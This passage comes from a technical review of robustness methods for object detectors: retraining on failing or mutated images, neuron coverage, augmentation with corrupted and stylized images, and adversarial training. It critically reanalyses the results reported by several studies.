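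In the first stage, Pavlitskaya and colleagues run three rounds of 1,000 images each. In the second, they mutate all the failing images again in five more rounds, expecting that an image that has caused one failure may cause others. They add the failing images and their originals to the 10,000 training images and retrain with the same procedure and settings as before.

To find adversarial failures, the researchers create the images in advance with the Daedalus attack and test them in three rounds of 500. They skip the second stage because the first already finds enough failures. The study has twenty retrained models, ten for each kind of failure.

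### The gains in mAP points

The original detector had an AP50 of 43.45 on clean images and 28.71 on adversarial ones, and its mPC, also measured as AP50, was 25.32. The paper gives the improvements only as percentages of these scores, so the scores after retraining in the table below are calculated from those percentages.

| Test images | Original | Retrained on natural failures (average of ten models) | Retrained on adversarial failures (average of ten models) |
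|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.45 | 54.8 (+11.4 points, or 26%) | 55.0 (+11.5 points, or 27%) |
| Corrupted (mPC) | 25.32 | 34.7 (+9.4 points, or 37%) | 34.4 (+9.1 points, or 36%) |
| Adversarial | 28.71 | 46.2 (+17.5 points, or 61%) | 47.2 (+18.4 points, or 64%) |

The introduction to the paper describes the largest improvement, 64.24%, as "percent points", but it amounts to about 18 points.

The models retrained on natural failures gained 9.4 points on corrupted images and 11.4 on clean ones. The paper also takes their larger percentage improvement on corrupted images as a sign of robustness, but that percentage is larger only because the original score on corrupted images was lower.

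A model retrained on natural failures at the 0.6 threshold gained the most on corrupted images. By the same calculation, its clean mAP rose from 43.45 to about 54.7 and its mPC from 25.32 to about 35.7. Its rPC rose from 58% to 65%, even though the gap between the two scores widened from 18.1 to 18.9 points. The higher clean score explains the rise, since it alone would have raised rPC to 67% if the gap had stayed at 18.1. In the other nineteen models, the gap grew to between 19.5 and 21.4 points.

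The retrained detectors still do much better than the original on corrupted images, which is a good reason for a developer to prefer them. But Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors with higher scores on clean images often lose about as many points to corruption as weaker ones. The gains on corrupted images here follow that pattern, so they could come from anything that makes a detector more accurate in general.

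### New scenes, longer training and stored attacks

The study doesn't include a model retrained on the new scenes without mutations. This control would be especially useful because the retraining set includes unaltered originals as well as failing images. The study also doesn't show whether a developer with 5,000 more labelled photographs would do better by searching for failures than by simply training on all of them.

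The kind of failing image seems to have mattered little for performance on clean images, where all twenty models improved by 24% to 28%, whether they had trained on darkened photographs or adversarial ones. The new scenes may not explain all of this gain. The adversarial search drew at most 1,500 images, adding at most 15% to the original 10,000 scenes, yet the clean score rose by 11.5 points. Longer training may also have contributed. The paper doesn't state whether retraining continued from the original detector's parameters. If it did, the new models had much more training in total.

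The summary of results lists improvements of 26.21% and 26.51% on "naturally mutated data", but the study describes only clean, corrupted and adversarial test sets. Both figures match the average gains on clean images almost exactly, so they appear to be the clean results under a different name. The paper therefore has no direct evidence that retraining on naturally mutated images that a detector fails on helps with new images mutated in the same way.

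On adversarial images, the gap in points did shrink, from 14.7 to 9.2 in the natural-failure model above. But the researchers made one adversarial image from each test image when they set up their datasets, and they don't mention making new ones against the retrained detectors. The retrained detectors therefore seem to have been tested on the original adversarial images. Models that had trained on no adversarial images came within a point, on average, of those that had, which would make sense if any retraining made the original adversarial images less harmful.

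### Milder failures and neuron coverage

The 0.6 threshold did better than the 0.3 threshold in only 12 of 30 comparisons, so the results don't consistently support Pavlitskaya and colleagues' conclusion that 0.6 works better because adding a larger number of less severe failures is more useful. The comparisons come from ten pairs of models that differ only in the threshold, each scored on clean, corrupted and adversarial images. For natural failures without any condition on neuron coverage, for example, the 0.6 version improved more on corrupted images (41% against 38%), but the 0.3 version improved more on adversarial ones (69% against 58%).

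Chance may explain some of these differences. The ten models retrained on natural failures scored between 43.3 and 48.4 on adversarial images, with no clear pattern. The paper also reports only one score for each way of choosing the images.

The study's main question was whether neuron coverage helps find useful failures. In software testing, coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests run. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, its individual computing units, whose output exceeds a set threshold for a given image. A related measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs above or below the range seen during training. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it.

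In eight of the ten models for each kind of failure, a mutated image had to increase coverage as well as lower AP. This condition gave no benefit:

| Retrained on | Test images | Average gain with coverage | Average gain without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures | Clean | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural failures | Corrupted (mPC) | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural failures | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
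| Adversarial failures | Clean | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial failures | Corrupted (mPC) | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial failures | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

The largest difference, in the last row, is only about one mAP point. A coverage condition can only remove images from the set of failures, so the models retrained with it may have had fewer training images.

The original detector's results also show that neuron coverage is a poor guide to which images are useful for retraining. With a threshold of 0.25, clean test images activated 64.8% of the neurons, adversarial images 69.3% and corrupted images 63.7%. Corruption greatly reduced the detector's accuracy without raising coverage, so a search that requires higher coverage could reject many useful images.

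Results from other image-recognition models mostly agree. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes research in which higher coverage was not associated with finding more adversarial examples, and optimising for coverage could even reduce the number found. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) offers some contrary evidence. When adversarial images were chosen for retraining, methods that use information from inside the network, including neuron boundary coverage, improved accuracy more than other existing methods, but in some cases random selection did best.

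Coverage can also be slow to calculate. In *FuzzInsight*, a search guided by neuron coverage took almost nine times as long as one guided by the fastest criterion, which measures how far images lie from the average of their class inside the network. A finer-grained version of neuron coverage took more than two days on average, compared with about two hours for the fastest criterion. Every search used one of the seven criteria, so the similar gains after retraining don't show whether any of them worked better than searching without one.

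### Pasting objects into photographs

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) compares failing images with randomly mutated ones, which the later person-detection study doesn't do. It presents MetaOD, a program that cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another. In one example, it pastes a bird near an elephant. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's outputs for two related inputs are consistent, so it doesn't need the correct answer for either. If the bird covers nothing, the detector should still find everything it found before. MetaOD ignores the detection of the bird and reports a failure if any other detection changes.

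Wang and Su tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of 292,206 images with pasted objects, 38,345 (13%) caused a failure. In a preliminary test, pasting an object near an existing one caused about 1.7 times as many failures as pasting it at a random place.

The retraining test started with an SSD detector trained on 900 photographs from BDD100K for 200,000 steps. Training then continued for another 10,000 steps in three ways.

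| Training images in the last 10,000 steps | Average mAP on clean test images |
|---|---|
| The 900 original photographs | 9.3 |
| The originals and 900 pasted images on which the detector fails | 10.5 |
| The originals and 900 pasted images not checked for failures | 8.6 |

This comparison is better than the one for person detection because all three versions trained for the same number of steps, the pasted images used the same 900 photographs as backgrounds, and the two larger sets were equal in size. More training and random pasting therefore can't explain the advantage of retraining on images the detector failed on.

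Chance could explain this result, however, because the test set had only 100 photographs and the paper reports one run of each version. Wang and Su call a gain of one point significant, citing surveys of object detectors, but a one-point gain is much weaker evidence on 100 photographs than on a benchmark with thousands. The detector had also already been trained for an unusually long time, going through its 900 photographs more than 10,000 times, so it had probably memorised many of them. A detector trained on more varied images might respond differently.

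The labels could also be a problem, because each pasted image kept the labels of its background photograph and the pasted object had no box. If MetaOD pasted a car into a street, training would teach the detector to treat that car as background. This might be why the unchecked images lowered the score, though Wang and Su suggest overfitting. But the failing images had the same labelling problem and still did better.

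The three scores also don't measure robustness, because all the test photographs were unaltered. Wang and Su didn't test whether the retrained detector made fewer errors on images with pasted objects.

Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, tested this with a version of YOLO and photographs from COCO. They pasted other objects at different distances from each object the detector had found, and calculated that object's failure rate from how often its detection changed. They then retrained the detector on images with objects pasted either where they had caused failures or at random locations. The average failure rate before retraining was 14.2%.

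| Pasted objects per training image | Failure rate after training with random locations | Failure rate after training with failure locations | Objects with more failures than before (failure locations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 12.5% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 10.3% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 11.4% | 32.4% |

Failure locations worked better than random locations in every row, and the difference was largest with three or more pasted objects. But even the best version had a higher failure rate than the original detector for about a quarter of the objects. With random locations, the failure rate rose for between 33% and 40% of the objects. An average can therefore hide many new failures, which a developer would only find by testing each object again.

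The retraining images came from photographs that had failed the first test, and the second test apparently used the same photographs. The detector may have learned to handle those particular scenes. The paper also doesn't report mAP, so retraining may have lowered the failure rate while reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

### Altered copies of the same traffic scenes

A more recent study, *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), made twelve kinds of changes to photographs of traffic lights. Some add weather such as rain or fog, others imitate camera problems such as motion blur, and the rest edit the lights themselves, for instance by turning a red light green. The study tested YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on two datasets. The altered images lowered mAP by 39.8% on average. After retraining, the detectors scored 67.5% higher on altered images than before, and their scores on clean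 images barely changed.

On LISA, one of the datasets, the original YOLOv5 detector scored 61.5 on clean images and about 41.6 on altered ones. A version retrained on all twelve changes together scored 60.8 on altered images and slightly better than the original on clean ones. Retraining nearly closed the gap of about 20 points between clean and altered images, so higher general accuracy can't explain the gain. In the person-detection study, the gap under corruption stayed the same or grew.

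New scenes can't explain the result either, because the altered training images were copies of photographs already in the training set. A difference in the amount of training is also unlikely to explain it for the models retrained on a single kind of change, because their training sets were 20% larger than the original one and training took only about 12% longer.

The test was easy in another way, however, because Lu and colleagues altered the training and test images with the same program, mostly at fixed settings. For example, the motion blur was the same size in both sets, and the snow was equally severe. The detectors clearly learned to handle these particular changes, but the results don't show how they would do with stronger blur or real snow. LISA also consists of continuous video, so if the researchers split it frame by frame, almost identical scenes could appear in both training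 and testing.

Lu and colleagues retrained on a random 20% of the altered copies, whether or not the detector had failed on them. Large gains are therefore possible without searching for failures, at least when the test images are altered in the same way as the training images.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether retraining images need to look natural, which the acceptance test in the person-detection study is meant to ensure. Human reviewers judged an average of 27.9% of the altered images in each group unnatural, and the checking took two person-months. YOLOv5 and YOLOX were then retrained without these images. Removing them barely changed YOLOv5's scores on clean test images and mostly lowered its scores slightly on altered ones. A strict acceptance test may therefore do little to improve retraining, but it is still important for judging whether a failure would matter in practice.

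### Failing images compared with random ones

A developer can also use failures to decide which new photographs to collect. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 aerial scenes with Google's image generator Imagen 3. They tested how well nine detectors, covering three designs and three training datasets, found vehicles in these scenes. All nine did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did worse in industrial ones. After the researchers added about 2,000 real photographs of each weak scene type to the training data, AP50 rose by between 0.9 and 13.4 points.

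When Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 had originally been trained on the DOTAv2 dataset, adding equal numbers of random images from two other datasets lowered their scores on most types of scene. Adding photographs of the types of scene they handled poorly raised their scores. But one of the two other datasets was COCO, which doesn't consist of aerial photographs. A fairer control would have used new aerial photographs of scenes that the detectors already handled well.

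The labelling may also have favoured the targeted photographs. Two AI models proposed boxes for these urban, industrial and desert photographs and for the generated test scenes, and a person approved or rejected the boxes. The random images came with labels from their own datasets. Part of the gain could therefore come from the detector learning to draw boxes in the style of the test labels. All the reported gains are on generated scenes, so they don't show how much the targeted photographs helped on real scenes.

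Studies of segmentation models have included better controls, with mixed results. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) compares retraining on images from several search methods with retraining on random realistic images. It scores the models by mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. Its own method, DESIGNATE, searches for failures that also differ from one another. On images of Mars, DESIGNATE led to an mIoU 0.05 higher than random images did, while another search method, DeepJanus, did no better than random images. On street scenes, a method called TACTIC did about as well as random images, extra training or no retraining.

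The same kind of search can work without labels. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) finds likely failures by checking for signs such as a change in the model's output when the image is flipped. Retraining on these images gave a median mIoU about 0.03 higher than extra training on the original images alone. DESIGNATE, which uses labels, scored another 0.03 higher.

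*Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection* (2025) trains an image generator to increase the detector's loss, so that it learns to produce cracks and potholes that the detector misses, rather than picking failures out of many random images. The detector then trains on these images along with the real ones. However, *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) added generated images to the training data for six detection datasets and found no consistent improvement. Filtering the images didn't reliably help either, and measures of image quality poorly predicted which ones would improve the detector.

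Many detectors already train with random flips, crops and changes of brightness, which overlap with the mutations used to find failures. Retraining on failing images may therefore help these detectors less. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023), a review of research on testing neural networks, found that studies rarely check this. Six of the papers it assessed used no data augmentation during retraining, three used only basic image transformations, and none combined their method with more advanced augmentation.

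## Training on corrupted, distorted and stylized images

Developers can pick some distortions in advance, such as noise or blur, and apply them to the training photographs, which is simpler than searching for failing images before retraining. This often greatly improves a detector's scores on the same distortions. How much it helps with other distortions is less certain. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a method that repaints the training photographs in the style of paintings and uses none of the test corruptions.

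### Which distortions, how strong and how many

The developer has to decide which distortions to use, how strong to make them, how many altered images to include, and whether to replace the originals or keep both.

Too much distortion in the training images can make a detector worse on clean ones. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) compares two ways of adding noise to the COCO images used to train a RetinaNet. Noise over the whole image raised mAP on noisy test images from 11.6 to 26.1 but lowered clean mAP from 33.2 to 29.3. Noise in only a patch of the image gave the same 26.1 on noisy images and raised clean mAP to 34.2. Tests on classifiers suggest that a network trained with noise everywhere learns to ignore fine detail, while a patch leaves the detail in the rest of the image usable. The RetinaNet tests used only this type of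 noise, so they don't show whether either method improves detection in images with blur or snow.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer (2024), in *Defending Object Detection Models against Image Distortions*, used all 15 benchmark corruptions. They trained YOLOv4 on the original PASCAL VOC images plus a distorted copy of every second image. This raised mPC by 10.1 points and lowered the score on clean images by 1.3.

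To avoid losing accuracy on clean images, they developed a method that distorts only part of each copy. It makes 100 distorted versions of a photograph, picks 75% of the photograph's pixels at random, and replaces each with a value drawn from that pixel's values across the distorted versions. The table shows the effect of adding more such copies.

| Partly distorted copies added | Clean AP50 | mPC |
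|---|---|---|
| none | 83.3 | 52.5 |
| 25% of the number of originals | 83.6 | 60.4 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 62.0 |
| 100% | 83.0 | 64.7 |

Adding altered copies of 25% of the images gave about two thirds of the gain from adding a copy of every image. Replacing 85% of the pixels instead of 75% raised mPC by another 0.8 points and lowered the clean score by 0.1.

Training on more kinds of distortion also helped. Training on four, one each from the noise, blur, weather and digital groups, raised mPC by 6.9 points, compared with 9.5 for all 15. If results had improved only on those four, they would have had to rise by an average of 26 points each. Blur and weather results rose far less than that even with training on all 15, so training on the four probably improved results on some of the other eleven too.

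### Adding stylized copies

Michaelis and colleagues wanted to make detectors more robust without training on any of their benchmark's corruptions. They used style transfer, which keeps the content of a photograph but replaces its textures with those of a randomly chosen painting. A car might get brushstrokes, but it keeps its outline and position, so its bounding box is still correct. Training on stylized images had already made classifiers more robust, apparently because they came to rely more on shape and less on texture.

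The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on stylized images only, or on the originals plus one stylized copy of each.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean mAP | mPC | Point gap | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | originals | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60.4% |
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | stylized only | 68.0 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 73.5% |
| PASCAL VOC (AP50) | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 24.2 | 69.9% |
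| COCO | originals | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | originals | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | stylized only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.5% |
| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 19.1 | 47.4% |

Training on both sets gave the highest mPC on every dataset. Replacing the originals lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points on PASCAL VOC and 7.9 on Cityscapes, while raising mPC slightly. On COCO, it lowered both.

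Adding stylized copies to the training set raised mPC on all three datasets while the clean score fell slightly, so higher general accuracy can't explain the gains. The copies show the same scenes as the originals, so new scenes can't explain them either. Doubling the training set may have meant more training, but that would normally raise the clean score too. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of robustness than those of the person-detection study, where clean mAP rose by more points than mPC.

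The drop in performance on clean COCO images is larger than the paper's discussion suggests. The paper gives gains in mPC as percentages of the old score, but its 0–2% losses on clean images seem to be in percentage points. As a percentage of the old score, the loss on COCO is 4.7%.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer got similar results when they added stylized copies to YOLOv4's training set. On PASCAL VOC, mPC rose by 8.0 points and the clean score by 0.6. On COCO, mPC rose by 3.0 points and the clean score fell by 1.7, the same drop as for Faster R-CNN.

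### Fog, snow and night

Michaelis and colleagues also tested the three Cityscapes detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, where the simulated fog thickens with distance.

| Training images | No fog | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| stylized only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

The gain from adding stylized copies grew from 2.0 points in light fog to 7.5 in dense fog. Even the detector trained only on stylized street scenes did better in dense fog than the one trained on the originals, although it started 7.9 points lower.

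The gains on real photographs from BDD100K were much smaller. For detectors trained on clear-weather images, stylized copies raised mAP from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow. For detectors trained on daytime images, mAP at night rose from 21.5 to 22.5. The paper notes that combined training helped in every case, and more in harder conditions. But gains of a point or less could be due to chance, and the large gains all come from simulated fog. The mild weather in many of the BDD100K photographs also left less room for improvement.

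### Stylizing only the pre-training images

Michaelis and colleagues tested several backbones that were first trained on stylized images for image classification, with the detector then trained on ordinary photographs. This helped less than stylizing the detector's own training images, though it would require less computation because many developers could share one robust backbone.

On PASCAL VOC, the best backbone had been trained on both ordinary and stylized versions of ImageNet, a large classification dataset. It raised mPC by 4.9 points, from 45.7 to 50.6, and lowered the clean score from 78.9 to 78.0. On COCO, the best result was a rise in mPC from 15.5 to 16.2, but the clean score rose by nearly as much, from 31.8 to 32.3. Adding stylized copies to the detector's training set had raised mPC more, by 7.6 points on VOC and 2.2 on COCO. The detectors in the backbone comparison used an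 older design without a neck, so only the gains can be compared. The gains from stylized backbones may be smaller because the later training on ordinary photographs partly restores the backbone's reliance on texture.

Training only the backbone on other alterations can also help. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports results on real photographs of fog, rain, sand and snow. The paper's average for these conditions includes the clear-weather score. Without that score, a backbone trained with a stronger set of augmentations raised the average from 23.3 to 25.9. The clear-weather score also rose, from 31.3 to 32.4, so the gain in bad weather was about 1.5 points larger than the gain in clear weather. A combination of two specialised backbones reached an average of 27.8, but its whole advantage came from snow, where it scored 33.4, more than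 it scored in clear weather.

### Training on the distortions in the test

The largest reported gains come from detectors trained on the same distortions they were tested on. In *Benchmarking Performance of Object Detection Under Image Distortions in an Uncontrolled Environment*, Beghdadi, Mallem and Beji (2022) applied ten distortions to COCO images. Some, such as haze and rain, affect the whole image, while others, such as motion blur on a single object, affect only part of it. Each distortion made up 5% of the training images for YOLOv4-tiny, so half of the images were distorted. These apparently replaced originals, because the total number of images hardly changed.

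The paper reports that robustness improved by 31.5%, which is the average percentage change in AP on the same ten distortions, not a gain in mAP points. The improvement was only about 4% for mild distortions but 70% for the strongest, where the original scores were lowest. The paper gives no score on clean images after retraining, but the retrained detector did 2.4% worse than the original on lightly compressed images, which suggests that retraining slightly reduces accuracy on clean ones.

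Beghdadi and colleagues also picked out COCO photographs that already had real noise, blur or other flaws. On these, AP rose by only 2.5% on average, or about 0.2 points. The contrast is clearest for motion blur, where AP rose 86% on simulated blur but fell 5% on real blur. The fall could be due to chance, since only 32 photographs had real motion blur. The researchers also point out that the real flaws were mild, and training had helped little with mild simulated distortions. Even so, the results on these photographs are almost no evidence that the gains on simulated distortions carry over to real ones.

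In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2023), Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues report a much larger benefit on real images. They darkened 20%, 50% or 70% of a set of COCO training images, retrained four detectors and tested them on ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light. All four detectors scored higher as the share of darkened images increased.

| Detector | ExDark, original | ExDark, 70% darkened | COCO, original | COCO, 70% darkened |
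|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, larger backbone | 51.9 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 77.9 |
| DETR, smaller backbone | 48.3 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| YOLOv4 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32.5 | 56.7 | 64.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are far larger on dark photographs than on clean ones, so better general accuracy can explain only part of the improvement on dark photographs. But the original detectors' COCO scores exactly match those of the ready-made detectors in the paper's first test, so the originals probably had no extra training. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of using darkened training images with the effect of retraining itself.

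It is also unclear why darkened images would help so much, since the four detectors already coped well with simulated darkness before retraining. They lost only 3 to 5 points when the researchers cut the brightness of COCO images to a fifth. To find out whether the darkening itself helped, the researchers would need to retrain the same detectors for equally long on undarkened photographs.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer found a smaller gain on real images. Their method raised YOLOv4's mPC on COCO by 9.2 points. On driving photographs with no added distortion, the same detector gained 1.7 points on KITTI and 1.2 on BDD100K. More than half of the KITTI gain came from one of five classes, bicycles, whose score rose from 4.1 to 9.3.

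### Why gains are often narrow

Training on one distortion can leave a network no better at handling another. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes classifiers that were fine-tuned on either noisy or blurred images and improved on that distortion but not on the other.

Mintun and colleagues found that classifiers tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training images. To measure this similarity, they describe each alteration by how it shifts the output of a classifier's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. If f(a) is the shift from a training alteration a, and f(c) the shift from a test corruption c, then

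distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over all sampled training alterations

The measure uses the nearest training alteration, not the average one, because a few similar images are enough. For example, solarizing an image is close to adding impulse noise, since both insert bright pixels.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues tested this by creating 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten that differed most from the 15 in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary classifier had about the same error rate on both sets. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

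| Training method | Error, usual corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Improvement, usual | Improvement, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Noise in patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Originals and stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Adding noise to patches of an image lost nearly all of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of an image, kept more than half, both alone and combined with DeepAugment, which alters the image inside a neural network. Broad methods like these are more likely to produce images that resemble a new corruption.

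Stylized training kept only a third of its advantage, although a stylized photograph doesn't look much like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that their measure doesn't cover this method, but they suggest that stylization mostly changes texture, so it may help mainly with fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new set. Part of the improvement that Michaelis and colleagues found in detectors could therefore be specific to their 15 corruptions.

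### Signs of the same pattern in detectors

None of these detector studies measures how similar its training and test distortions are. *SimROD* (2021), a paper on adapting detectors to new conditions, warns that augmentation can overfit to a few corruption types, but it cites only the work on classifiers as evidence. Several detector results are still consistent with this kind of overfitting.

*Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on Cityscapes-C. The table shows the results averaged within each group of corruptions.

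| Training method | Clean mAP | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Colour and lighting changes | 42.7 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 18.1 |
| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 20.8 |

Training on images with altered colour and lighting raised mean performance under corruption (mPC) from 15.4 to 16.9. The effect varied by corruption, with the score rising by 7.1 points on brightness and 6.2 on fog but falling by 2.4 on glass blur.

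Lee and colleagues' OA-Mix improved performance on all four groups without reducing it on clean images. It divides the image into regions, alters each one differently, then blends the result with the original. Where an object barely stands out, it keeps more of the original so that the object doesn't disappear.

Stylized training may have lowered clean mAP by only 0.1 points, rather than the 5.9 points implied by the same comparison from Lee and colleagues. They list a clean score of 36.3 and an mPC of 17.2 for stylized training, against a clean baseline of 42.2. Michaelis and colleagues reported the same two scores for stylized training, but their detector's clean score without it was 36.4. If Lee and colleagues took the scores from there, 36.4 is the correct baseline. Stylized training raised mPC by 5.0 points, close to OA-Mix's 5.4.

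Even training a detector on the same corruption it is tested on doesn't guarantee a large gain. Ofori-Oduro and Amer trained YOLOv4 equally on all 15 test corruptions. On COCO, it regained about 75% of the score it had lost to impulse noise and 58% for Gaussian noise, but only 19% for snow, 14% for motion blur and 10% for zoom blur.

This may be because their method replaces scattered pixels one at a time. A copy made from blurred versions therefore probably looks grainy as well as blurred, so most of the training images may resemble noise. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, gained 13.9 points, while the other three blurs gained less than 5 each. Mintun and colleagues also found that glass blur behaves more like noise than blur. Adversarial training images may have similar limits, since Kotyan and Vargas (2023) found in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object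 Detectors* that these images improved detection under most corruptions but worsened it under snow and fog.

Ofori-Oduro and Amer also tested four distortions left out of training: Gaussian blur, speckle noise, spatter and saturation. The average score rose from 63.1 to 68.8 with their method and to 67.9 with stylized copies. This is a weak test of transfer, because Gaussian blur and speckle noise closely resemble defocus blur and shot noise, which were in the training set. Mintun and colleagues warn that these four are too similar to the usual 15 to check whether a gain is general. The 0.9-point difference between the two methods is also small, since mPC had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across repeated runs on the usual corruptions.

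A better test could use COCO-Degradation, a benchmark by Becker and colleagues. Besides the usual corruptions, it includes 24 distortions from image-quality research and 16 camera and system failures. Researchers could train on one group and test on distortions from the other groups that look different from those used in training.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often changes the detector or the training procedure instead of only adding distorted copies. The method in *Suppress and Diversify* compares how a network's first filters respond to clean and corrupted images early in training. It keeps the filters whose response changes least and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged versions of the ones it kept. This raised mAP on COCO-C by 0.5 to 2.2 points across seven detectors. YOLOv5s gained the most, rising from 19.9 to 22.1, but lost 0.7 points on clean images. YOLOv8s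 gained 1.5 points and lost 1.1 on clean images.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an mPC on Cityscapes-C 13.8 higher (apparently in points) than Lee and colleagues' full method. But the new detector also uses DINOv2, a strong pretrained backbone. It beat a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone by 6.3, so more than half of the 13.8 probably doesn't come from the new training method. On a corrupted version of BDD100K, mPC rose from 41.3 to 43.6 with the same backbone.

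Training on distorted images can still help when the detector is also redesigned. In *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026), adding random blur and noise during training made all the tested detectors more robust at finding vehicles in drone images. With this training, the basic detector kept 92.0% of its AP50 on clean images when tested under simulated degradation, and a redesigned one kept 97.1%, averaged over five runs.

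The newer methods may have the same limits as the older ones. *Suppress and Diversify* tests only classifiers on the dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues. Applying the new method to a classifier already trained with AugMix lowered its error score on the usual corruptions from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on the dissimilar ones from 74.8 to 75.4. The paper also tests detectors on real photographs, where Faster R-CNN gained 1.6 points on rainy nights and 0.4 in rain at dusk.

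## Adversarial training of object detectors

In adversarial training, the training program alters images at every step to fool the detector and then trains the detector on them, so the alterations change as the detector learns. This makes detectors much harder to fool but considerably less accurate on clean images. Li and colleagues' best recipe raised the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 0.1 to 32.2 under a direct attack, and lowered it from 80.4 to 69.7 on clean images.

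### The objective and the training loop

As described earlier, an attacker looks for the change δ to an image x that makes the detector's loss L(x + δ, θ, y) as large as possible. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that keep this worst case small:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

No one can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a detector, so the program approximates it with an attack. For each batch of images, it runs a gradient attack such as PGD against the detector's current parameters. It then takes an ordinary training step toward the outer minimum, adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

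With ten attack steps, each parameter update needs eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Li and colleagues mostly use free adversarial training, which takes less computation. A single backward pass can supply the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters, so the program updates both at once. It processes each batch four times in a row so that the changes to the pixels build up, and it makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. The total computation is then close to that of ordinary training.

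This shortcut worked about as well as full ten-step training, which took about ten times as long. Faster R-CNN scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack with the shortcut, compared with 68.9 and 32.4 with full training. Reducing the number of repeats from four to two raised the clean score to 75.7 but lowered the score under attack to 25.7.

### When the classification and localisation losses conflict

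An object detector has at least two losses to attack, one for the class and one for the box, whereas a classifier has one. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that the gradients of these two losses differ in size and often in direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel slightly would raise the classification loss by 3 units and lower the localisation loss by 2. An attack on the total loss would brighten the pixel, for a net increase of 1, even though this makes the object easier to localise. If one gradient is much larger than the other, it determines the direction of the change for nearly every pixel.

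Zhang and Wang's method, MTD, keeps the two searches apart. It makes two adversarial versions of each training image, one that raises the classification loss and one that raises the localisation loss, and trains on the version with the higher total loss. They tested it on SSD with PASCAL VOC images. Training on attacks against the total loss gave a clean score of 38.7 and a score of 18.3 under a classification attack, while MTD gave 48.0 and 29.1. (*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) also found that training on attacks against the total loss worked no better than attacking the classification loss alone.)

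The classification and localisation losses are linked because both tasks use the same backbone. Training SSD only on localisation attacks still raised its score under a classification attack from 1.5 to 23.7.

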